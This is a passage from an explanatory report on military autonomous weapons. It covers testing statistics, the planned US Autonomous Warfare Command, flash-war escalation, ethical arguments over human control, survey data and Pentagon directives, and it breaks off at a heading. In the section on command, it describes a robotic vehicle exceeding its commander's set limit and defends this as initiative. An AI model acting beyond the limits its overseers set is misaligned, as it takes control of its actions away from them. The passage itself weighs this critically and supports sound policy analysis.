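Copies of the same software also repeat the same error. Suppose 100 soldiers each have a 1% chance of misidentifying a vehicle, and their mistakes are independent. On average one soldier is wrong, and the chance that ten or more are wrong is less than one in ten million. Now suppose that 1% of situations fool a recognition program, and that 100 drones running it all meet the same situation. The average is still one error per 100 drones, but all 100 fail together in 1% of situations and none fail in the rest. Real fleets fall between these extremes, since the drones see a scene from different angles. A few successful missions would give a commander little warning of one in which many drones fail together.

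### What testing can show

To demonstrate that a failure is rare takes a surprisingly large number of tests. Let *p* be the probability of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *p* needs enough trials to make that chance no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small.

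The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim of a one-in-a-thousand failure rate. A reliable weapon can also fail the test by bad luck. A drone whose true failure rate is one in 3,000 has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

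The result applies only to the conditions tested. Three thousand flights over a desert range in June don't establish a failure rate for a forest in January. Nor do they count as 3,000 independent trials if they all pass the same ten lorries. A force that wants the same assurance in each of desert, forest, town and snow needs about 12,000 trials. Changing the recognition model can make the old results out of date.

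Testers can reduce the cost by flying a drone with no explosive and recording what it would have attacked, or by running the software on stored video. Simulation can add millions of cases if it resembles the world closely enough, which also needs testing. Trials can't cover decoys that the enemy hasn't invented yet. Enemies will also look for conditions in which the weapon fails and try to create more of them, so the failure rate in war may be well above the one measured on a test range.

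### The US Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the US armed forces. The Pentagon aims to establish it by 1 October 2027. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing to set it up, under Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

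The Autonomous Warfare Command's remit extends beyond weapons that choose their own targets. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its approved mission to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which include piloted drones and robots that carry supplies. Hegseth wants large numbers of cheap systems alongside expensive ones, and the mission statement refers to "winning the cost exchange", meaning that American weapons should cost less than what they destroy.

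The command is still a plan. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The separate budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need legislation. A Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would authorise a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support looked uncertain. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo that Vincent obtained, if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers.

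Project Agincourt is already changing how the Pentagon chooses systems. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the project will test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, West and Strasiser wrote that "evidence will decide outcomes". The Pentagon is to expand or cut systems based on their results in competitions, exercises and combat.

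Combat tests weapons against real jamming and a real enemy, which a test range can't fully reproduce. CSIS argues that the United States has to start experimenting now, in exercises it controls, because Russia learns from every engagement. But combat reveals more about whether a weapon works than about how often it hits the wrong target. A unit soon notices that its drones have destroyed 20 tanks, but it may never find out that they also hit a tractor. To support a claim of one wrong attack in a thousand, someone would have to determine what was hit in each of about 3,000 attacks.

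### When both sides automate

Automated systems on opposing sides can also create danger by reacting to each other in ways that neither side intended.

Two rival navies in a strait might each protect their ships with drones, programmed to send two to meet every one that approaches. Each navy could honestly describe this rule as defensive. But if a storm blew a single drone off course, the other navy's software would send two, the first navy's would answer with four, and so on. If each response took five seconds, the tenth would come within 50 seconds and involve 1,024 drones. An officer who noticed at the fourth response would have about 30 seconds before the tenth to find out what was happening and stop it.

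Scharre calls the extreme version of this a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events from trading records. They found that an investment company was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

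High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders, which US authorities said had contributed to the crash. How much each cause mattered is still disputed, but the records show how programs that follow simple rules can amplify one another's actions.

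An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Scharre stresses that war has no equivalent of a stock exchange that can pause both sides, and the sinking of a ship can't be cancelled the way a trade can. A state could limit its own weapons, for instance by requiring a person's approval after the first ten shots, but an enemy who learned of the limit might send 11 missiles. Falling prices in a market also attract buyers, whereas an attack tends to provoke another. Trading firms can learn how their programs interact because the programs meet every day, but two countries' weapons may meet for the first time in a crisis, with each side keeping its software secret.

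Other differences make a flash war less likely than the analogy suggests. Drones and missiles take time to reach their targets, and supplies run out. A cruise missile travelling at 800 km/h takes 15 minutes to cover 200 km, which may give leaders time to talk. People may also be more cautious than a machine. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a false computer warning of five American nuclear missiles. He doubted that a real attack would involve so few and, acting partly on a hunch, did not report it as one.

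No flash war has happened, and Scharre expects large-scale automated combat to take decades. He thinks it will come first in cyberwarfare, where operations already run at machine speed and no weapon has to physically travel to its target.

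## The arguments over human control of weapons

Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners were arguing about autonomous weapons long before most armies had drones that could pick a target. Some of their objections concern what today's machines can do, while others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Writing each argument as numbered premises makes it easier to see which kind it is and which premise its critics reject.

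### Legal judgement

Human Rights Watch made the legal argument in 2012, in a report that helped to start the campaign for a ban. In outline it runs:

1. An attack is lawful only if someone has distinguished the target from civilians and judged that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.
2. When an autonomous weapon attacks, the machine has to make those judgements.
3. Machines cannot make them.
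4. Attacks by autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defend a version of the third premise on principle. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which rejects their view, they hold that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code and that machines can't act for the right reasons. The first claim is somewhat weaker now that a language model can weigh up a described scene and give reasons without anyone writing rules for it. Testing such a machine is a harder problem, because lawyers have no agreed formula for excessive harm that engineers could check its judgments against. Engineers could compare its judgments with those of experienced commanders, but commanders also disagree.

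Defenders of the weapons, such as the American law professor Michael Schmitt, mostly dispute the second premise. They argue that the law places its duties on people, and that a commander can often fulfil them before launch. Someone who sends a radar-hunting drone over empty desert has already distinguished the target from civilians by choosing the desert and the type of radar.

This reply works less well in a town. Suppose a drone will attack one tank, and the commander knows of 20 places where it might find one. Nineteen are deserted, but 40 people are queuing for water at the other. If the tank is equally likely to be at each place, the attack endangers two civilians on average, which the commander may accept in return for a tank. But anyone who saw the tank beside the queue would refuse to fire. Judging proportionality in advance can therefore permit the kind of attack that the rule exists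 to prevent.

The legal argument therefore counts heavily against using autonomous weapons where civilians may come and go between launch and attack, unless the weapons can detect them and hold fire. It doesn't rule out autonomous weapons in general.

### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom to hold responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. His argument is roughly this:

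1. To fight justly, an army must be able to hold someone responsible for wrongful killings.
2. The designers are not responsible, because a sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, for the same reason.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. An army that uses such weapons therefore cannot fight justly.

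Philosophers call this the responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "fatalists", who think nothing can close the gap, from "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) disputes the third premise on the grounds that the commander chose to activate the weapon, knowing that it would act by itself and might make mistakes. This is a good reason to blame a commander who took an unreasonable risk, for example by sending a drone that confuses tractors with tanks over farmland at harvest time, but not one who took every sensible precaution and was unlucky. However, a well-maintained bomb can also go astray, and few people conclude from this that bombs are impermissible.

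Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that this doctrine deepens the accountability problem rather than solving it. A machine can't form criminal intent, and an attack at machine speed may give the commander no warning.

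The state's responsibility is less in doubt. Under international law, a state answers for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a program carried out the attack. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states answer for such harm without proof of any individual's guilt. Her proposal casts doubt on Sparrow's first premise, since an army could compensate victims and correct its methods without finding a culprit. However, a state can investigate itself thoroughly without publishing anything.

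*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) borrows a classification from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci that separates three ways responsibility can be missing: there may be no one to blame, no one who can explain what happened, or no one in a position to prevent it. Recordings of what a drone's sensors detected would help with explanation, and an officer with the power to ground the whole fleet would help with prevention, but neither provides a person to blame. Explanations can also be missing when people approve a strike, as with the school at Minab.

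An army can also close the gap unfairly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the person nearest a machine takes the blame for a failure of the wider system. The Army board that wanted to reprimand an officer after Patriot shot down an American F-18 arguably shifted blame this way, since the crews had followed their training. Hepworth and colleagues maintain that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people decide to deploy every system. That is true, but it doesn't settle which of those people deserves blame, or whether any of them does.

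Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reply that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, not who is responsible. So a weapon that lowered the risk to every civilian in its path could be acceptable even if nobody was to blame for the deaths it still caused. This seems the best answer to Sparrow's conclusion, but his practical point remains. A state that wants someone to explain an attack, or to stop the next one, has to appoint that person before it launches the drones.

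### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, objected to autonomous weapons even where they hit the right people. One way to put his argument is:

1. Respect for human dignity requires that whoever decides to kill a person has considered that person as a human being.
2. A machine cannot do this, because it only compares sensor data with a profile.
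3. Killing by a machine's decision therefore violates dignity, even if the target is lawful.

The usual reply is that shelling is no more respectful. An artillery crew that fires into a wood 20 km away knows nothing about the soldiers there and has not considered any of them individually. If the first premise is true, it rules out artillery and most bombing as well. A defender of Heyns could answer that the crew at least decided to kill whoever was in the wood, but a commander who launches a drone has also decided to kill whoever matches its profile.

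The dignity argument is more convincing when a machine chooses between people. Suppose a drone watches 30 men in a market and attacks the three whose clothes and movements match a profile. No person decided which of the men should die. With the shells, neither a person nor a machine chose between people. Ship defences that shoot down missiles do not raise this issue, and a weapon that hunts tanks selects vehicles, though it kills the crews. The argument therefore supports restricting weapons that select people more strongly than it supports banning all autonomous weapons.

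Sparrow later concluded in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts, relies more directly on moral feeling. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* calls for a new "Principle of Human Control", which need not follow from existing law or philosophy. ICRAC bases the principle on what it regards as an almost universal repugnance at machines that decide to kill. Surveys can test whether the repugnance is really so widespread.

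### Reliability

The argument from reliability is more modest:

1. An army should not use a weapon unless it has good evidence that the weapon seldom attacks the wrong target.
2. For present AI systems, in the conditions of war, this evidence does not exist.
3. Armies should therefore not yet let these systems select and attack targets by themselves.

In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, citing unreliability. That objection is plausible for general-purpose models such as Claude, but it is too broad if it covers every autonomous weapon. A ship's missile defence system does one narrow job, and armed forces have decades of experience with it.

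Wood and colleagues raise the same doubt about a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose makers trained its recognition software on more than 800,000 images. They calculate that this equals just over nine hours of film at cinema speed, and ask whether it is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers can choose varied images, which would teach a program more than nine hours of film of one road would. But the number of training images, whether high or low, is a poor guide to reliability, so a buyer needs to know how often the missile picked the wrong vehicle in trials.

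Critics of the first premise ask what the army would do without the drone. If the alternative is an artillery barrage on the same village, a drone that picks the wrong target one time in 20 may well kill fewer civilians. This is a fair point as long as the drone replaces the barrage, but an army with both might fire the barrage and then send the drone after the survivors.

### A lower barrier to killing

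*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists two further objections among the main ones, that autonomous weapons make wars or killings more likely and that they support killing outside the law. The argument about war is:

1. Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die.
2. Autonomous weapons reduce those deaths.
3. They therefore make wars more likely.

Armour, cruise missiles and piloted drones also protect the soldiers who use them, and hardly anyone wants to endanger soldiers to keep politicians cautious. Cheap autonomous weapons can help a small country defend itself, which might deter an attack. The first premise is probably true, but the conclusion depends on whether the weapons help attackers more than defenders, and nobody has shown that they do.

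The argument about repression is stronger:

1. A ruler who wants to kill opponents on a large scale needs many people to carry out the orders.
2. Some of those people may refuse.
3. Autonomous weapons do not refuse.
4. They therefore remove a check on mass killing.

Soldiers' refusal to follow orders has sometimes protected people from those in power. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special-forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup, which then collapsed. This protection is unreliable, and in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, militias killed hundreds of thousands of people with machetes and small arms. Armed drones could weaken the protection further, because a ruler with enough of them would need only the few people who launch and repair them. A country's own rules on human control would give little protection against such a ruler, who could rewrite them.

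### The case for autonomous weapons

The best-known moral case in favour comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin:

1. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger, revenge and exhaustion.
2. A machine has no such feelings, and it can hold its fire because it need not protect itself.
3. Engineers can build the law into its controls.
4. Autonomous weapons could therefore obey the law better than soldiers do.

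*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes Arkin's 2009 book as an attempt to design weapons that would be more reliably ethical than human combatants. The design's central component, an "ethical governor", checks each proposed attack against stored legal rules and the mission's orders before the weapon can fire. It then estimates the harm to civilians and blocks any attack that breaks a rule.

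The third premise is the weak point. A governor can apply a rule against attacking schools only if it correctly identifies a building as a school, and an outdated database would cause it to make a mistake as easily as one misled the planners of the Minab strike. Its lawfulness also depends on whether the people who write its rules follow the law.

Feelings can prevent crimes, too. At My Lai in 1968, an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between US soldiers and the Vietnamese villagers they were about to kill. Arkin's second premise doesn't require autonomy, because the pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in no danger either and can also wait. An army could even get much of what Arkin wants by installing the governor on piloted weapons, where it could block a person's shot but never fire one itself.

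A second case rests on military necessity in defence:

1. A state may defend its forces and its people against attack.
2. Some attacks come too fast, or in too great a number, for people to approve each response.
3. A state may therefore let machines select and engage the targets in those attacks.

A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second may come over a ship's horizon 27 km away, which leaves 90 seconds before it hits. If ten arrive together, an officer who had to approve each interception would have nine seconds for each. Many opponents of autonomous weapons accept this argument for letting a ship's defences fire without a person approving each shot. It doesn't apply to a drone sent out to look for tanks, because an attacker can usually choose the time and place.

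Advocates of wider use rely on competition between states:

1. An army whose weapons decide faster, and keep working without a radio link, will defeat one whose weapons wait for a person.
2. Defeat by an aggressor is worse than the risks of autonomous weapons.
3. No state should therefore give them up alone.

Hepworth and colleagues support the first premise, pointing out that constant human control needs a constant radio link, which the enemy can attack. Wood and colleagues expect commanders to start seeing the person in control as a bottleneck as combat speeds up. The evidence from war is weaker, because most drones in Ukraine still have pilots, and fibre-optic cables have solved part of the jamming problem without autonomy. Faster decisions are also an advantage only if they are good decisions.

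Even if all its premises are true, the argument from competition shows only that a state shouldn't abstain alone. It is a much weaker objection to a treaty. Suppose two rivals would both be safer if neither had the weapons, but each would be better off having them whatever the other did. Neither would give them up alone, but both would gain from an agreement they could verify. Verification is difficult, though, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical.

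### What better technology would change

If a weapon picked the right target more often than the best soldiers did, in every kind of terrain, the reliability argument against it would no longer apply. Much of the legal argument would no longer apply either, but the part about proportionality would remain until the weapon could also detect people nearby and assess whether their deaths would be excessive.

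Better technology would widen the responsibility gap. If a weapon attacks the wrong target one time in ten, a commander who launches it near civilians is reckless and deserves the blame. If it does so one time in 10,000, launching it may be reasonable, and nobody will be to blame when it kills someone by mistake. Such deaths would be far rarer, though, so Simpson and Müller's reply becomes more persuasive as the weapons improve.

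More reliable weapons would not affect the dignity argument, which does not depend on mistakes. The fear of repression would grow, because a weapon that reliably recognises soldiers could probably recognise protest organisers. Arkin's case would improve most, but only for armies that want to obey the law. The argument from competition would also strengthen, because a state that abstained would be giving up a better weapon.

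### Public attitudes in nine countries

ICRAC believes that almost everyone who has thought about machines deciding to kill finds the idea abhorrent. The best recent evidence is in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for the study between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries, with quotas for age, sex and region. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

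Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The mildest was analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The most extreme was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Respondents also used a seven-point scale to rate how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

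| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
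| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

In every country, the fully autonomous system was the least acceptable of the six uses, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the last column. Spaniards, for example, strongly agreed that machines should never make such decisions, but rated a machine that makes them as fairly appropriate.

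The question's wording may explain part of the contradiction. It described a defence system and enemy units but didn't mention civilians or mistakes, so people may have pictured something like a missile shield. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral objections would have mattered more if the question had been about an offensive weapon.

The averages may also make the public look more accepting than it is, because people with stronger moral objections were more likely to rate none of the six uses. The share of "cannot assess" answers ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Comparisons between countries are approximate, since their respondents may use the scale differently.

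General opinions about AI predicted the answers better than moral principle did. Average support across the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each additional point of belief in AI's benefits, and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had no detectable association with this average, but it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system.

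To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. These respondents may have reasoned, as in the argument from competition, that a country can't leave a dangerous technology to its rivals, but a single survey can't show whether they did.

The survey counts against ICRAC's claim of near-universal repugnance, at least for a defensive system on a battlefield. Soldiers may care about other things. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US cadets were more willing to deploy with robots that people directed than in teams that the machine directed.

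### Four standards of control

The survey used the term "human control" without defining it, as politicians and generals often do. Four definitions show how much the term's meaning can vary.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. Article 36 wanted people to have such control over each attack. In a paper later that year, it explained that this requires people to have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person to take a positive action to start the attack, and those involved to answer for the result.

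In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control that don't require anyone to watch the system. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the commander would not want to hit a tank next to a school bus, the weapon must hold its fire when a bus pulls up beside the tank. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. Liu and Xu explain that the conditions build on an older theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an act if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

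The American standard, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises it, requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. According to Liu and Xu, the United States has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. "Appropriate" is hardly more precise, but it makes clear that the amount of judgement can vary with the weapon and the situation.

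Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a mission and the machine works out the rest. They add that people must first test and certify the machine for such missions.

Their own example shows a difficulty with letting a machine exceed its limits when it can't reach its commander. A robotic vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander has told it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, which it probably is when the aim is to save a life. If the vehicle had been carrying a missile and the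 limit had been a distance from houses, exceeding it could have killed the people inside.

### The standards applied to two weapons

In the first case, a warship on the open sea detects incoming missiles, and the captain switches its defences to automatic mode. For the next 90 seconds the system picks which objects to shoot at, but the crew can still turn it off.

If the whole raid counts as one attack, the ship meets Article 36's standard, because the captain chose the moment and can see on radar what else is nearby. If each interception counts as a separate attack, the ship fails, as would almost any missile defence. The ship meets the tracking condition as long as the system reliably distinguishes missiles from airliners, and the tracing condition if the captain knows how automatic mode behaves. The officer who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 did not realise that they would fire,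 and so would have failed the tracing condition. The ship easily meets the American standard, because there is no time for the captain to exercise more judgement. It also meets the command standard, because the mission is simple and the captain has set its limits.

In the second case, a commander sends a drone that has no radio link to hunt tanks for an hour in a district where civilians live. The commander picks the district and the target profile, and no one sees the tanks before the drone attacks them.

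Under Article 36's standard the mission is unacceptable, because the commander lacks information about what surrounds each tank. The drone also fails the tracking condition if it recognises tanks but takes no account of the people beside them. Better software could make it meet that condition, but would not make the mission acceptable under Article 36's standard. The American standard gives no definite answer, because officials could disagree about whether choosing the district and the hour was an appropriate level of judgement. The command standard would allow the mission if tests had shown that the drone kept to its limits, but the order to spare civilians would leave the drone to judge how many were too many.

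| Standard | Ship's missile defence | Drone hunting tanks among civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Met, if the raid counts as one attack | Not met |
| Tracking and tracing | Met, if the system can tell missiles from airliners and the captain understands it | Not met unless the drone responds to civilians nearby |
| Appropriate human judgement | Met | Unclear |
| Meaningful human command | Met | Met, if tests show that the drone keeps to its limits |

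Each standard has a practical drawback. An inspector could use the mission records to check whether Article 36's requirements were met, but those requirements rule out some attacks that a very good machine might carry out safely. Tracking comes closest to what people want from control, but it is hard to prove that a program responds to the right reasons in untested situations. The American phrase leaves the decision to officials, and outsiders can't easily tell when those officials are wrong. The command standard relies most heavily on the certification, and Hepworth and colleagues don't specify how to carry it out.

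A commander could also change the mission rather than the drone. If the commander first watched a single field on video and then gave the drone five minutes to search it instead of an hour, a car travelling at 50 km/h could reach the field in that time only from within about 4 km. If the roads were clear for that distance and no one lived nearby, the same drone with the same software would arguably meet all four standards.

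## Directives, contracts and treaty talks

A commander may limit a drone to five minutes over an empty field, instead of an hour over a populated district, out of caution or because a rule requires it. The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous ones. Armed forces also work under their own government's laws and orders and the contracts for the software they buy. American rules are among the most detailed any country has published. They differ in whom they bind and how easily someone can set them aside.

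| Rule | Whom it binds | How someone can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon and the armed forces | The deputy defense secretary can waive its senior reviews, and the Pentagon can rewrite it |
| NSPM-11, a 2026 presidential memorandum | National-security agencies | Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, and a president can replace it |
| Act of Congress | The whole government | Only by a new act, unless the act itself allows waivers |
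| Supply contract | The company and the agency that signed it | By agreement between them |
| Treaty | States that join it | States can amend it or withdraw under its terms |

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The current version covers armed systems from design to use in battle. It excludes software that attacks computer networks by itself, however much damage that software could do.

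Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must also pass realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat it, and complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator for further input, though a drone that has lost its radio link can't ask and so has to stop.

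Most autonomous weapons also need two approvals, each from three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review the design. They must verify that it allows for human judgement, limits each attack in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also check the safeguards against tampering, the preliminary legal review, and the plans for testing and for following the Pentagon's ethical principles on AI.

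The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official for the review before the weapon enters operational use. The officials now need results instead of plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have adequate training and clear procedures for switching functions off. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail, and lawyers must have finished a full review.

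The directive calls for the risk of unintended attacks to fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon remains effective, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Reviewers therefore have to decide whether one wrong attack in a hundred is acceptable, or one in ten thousand. Their choice determines whether a few hundred flawless trials would be enough evidence or tens of thousands would be needed.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews but still need testing and legal review. They are semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defences of crewed bases and vehicles, supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The two exemptions for defences cover only weapons that fire at objects, such as missiles and drones.

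| Weapon | Senior reviews? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that can attack only a launcher its operator has marked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's missile defence that the crew can stop | No | Protects a crewed ship from incoming objects |
| Supervised gun that guards an uncrewed boat against drones | No | Protects an uncrewed vessel from incoming objects |
| Supervised gun that guards a base and selects people as targets | Yes | The exemption doesn't cover attacks on people |
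| Drone that searches for launchers without a radio link | Yes | Selects its own targets away from any defended site |
| Software that puts a launcher on a target list | No | Not a weapon, so the directive doesn't apply |

A drone with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode needs the reviews too, even if its crews normally mark each target themselves.

A weapon may need to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. A drone approved for finding launchers in a desert would presumably need new approval to hunt them in a forest. The directive doesn't say how much retraining makes an algorithm substantially different, and an army that updates its software after every battle could face this question often.

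The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for the waiver. A waiver removes the senior officials' veto but leaves in place the separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement.

Officers and officials often claim that the directive requires a human in the loop. When an American colonel said so in 2021, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong". The 2023 version didn't add such a requirement. Yet in June 2026 a defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a person had always been in the loop whenever the armed forces used autonomous functions.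 That claim contradicts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Outsiders can't easily check how the reviews work. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about them, a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having a policy, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Pentagon can fairly keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but it could publish how many weapons officials approve, refuse or exempt each year without revealing much to an enemy.

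A recent audit suggests that the ethical requirements are weaker in practice than on paper. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding in the way a directive is. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are also too few to show how common these problems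 are.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. The order is one paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national-security agencies to adopt AI faster and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. NSPM-11 binds those agencies but gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

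Trump said little about what the new directive should contain. The directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable rather than requiring a person to approve each attack. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, that definition would exclude drones beyond radio contact, but nothing else in the text suggests that Trump wanted to ban them.

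By early December, three months after the deadline, no new version had become public. Vincent's report of 2 December on deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't mention one. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. As far as the public record shows, the 2023 text still applies.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the short deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, which DefenseScoop obtained and reported in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He argued that a poorly tested weapon could harm American interests as well as civilians. It could kill American or allied troops, or people in a country that hosts an American base, and the host might then close the base or its airspace. An enemy who understood this could trick the weapon into such a mistake.

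Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's 2023 revision and co-wrote the automation-bias experiments, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he and Nguyen find more continuity than change in the memorandum and call an update sensible, but doubt whether people will trust this White House to keep its promises of accountability. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, dismisses those promises as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Horowitz's confidence carries some weight because he helped write the rules under revision. But reliability is only one of the things the reviews check, and an army can want a reliable weapon without worrying much about harm to people near the target.

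### The new targeting doctrine

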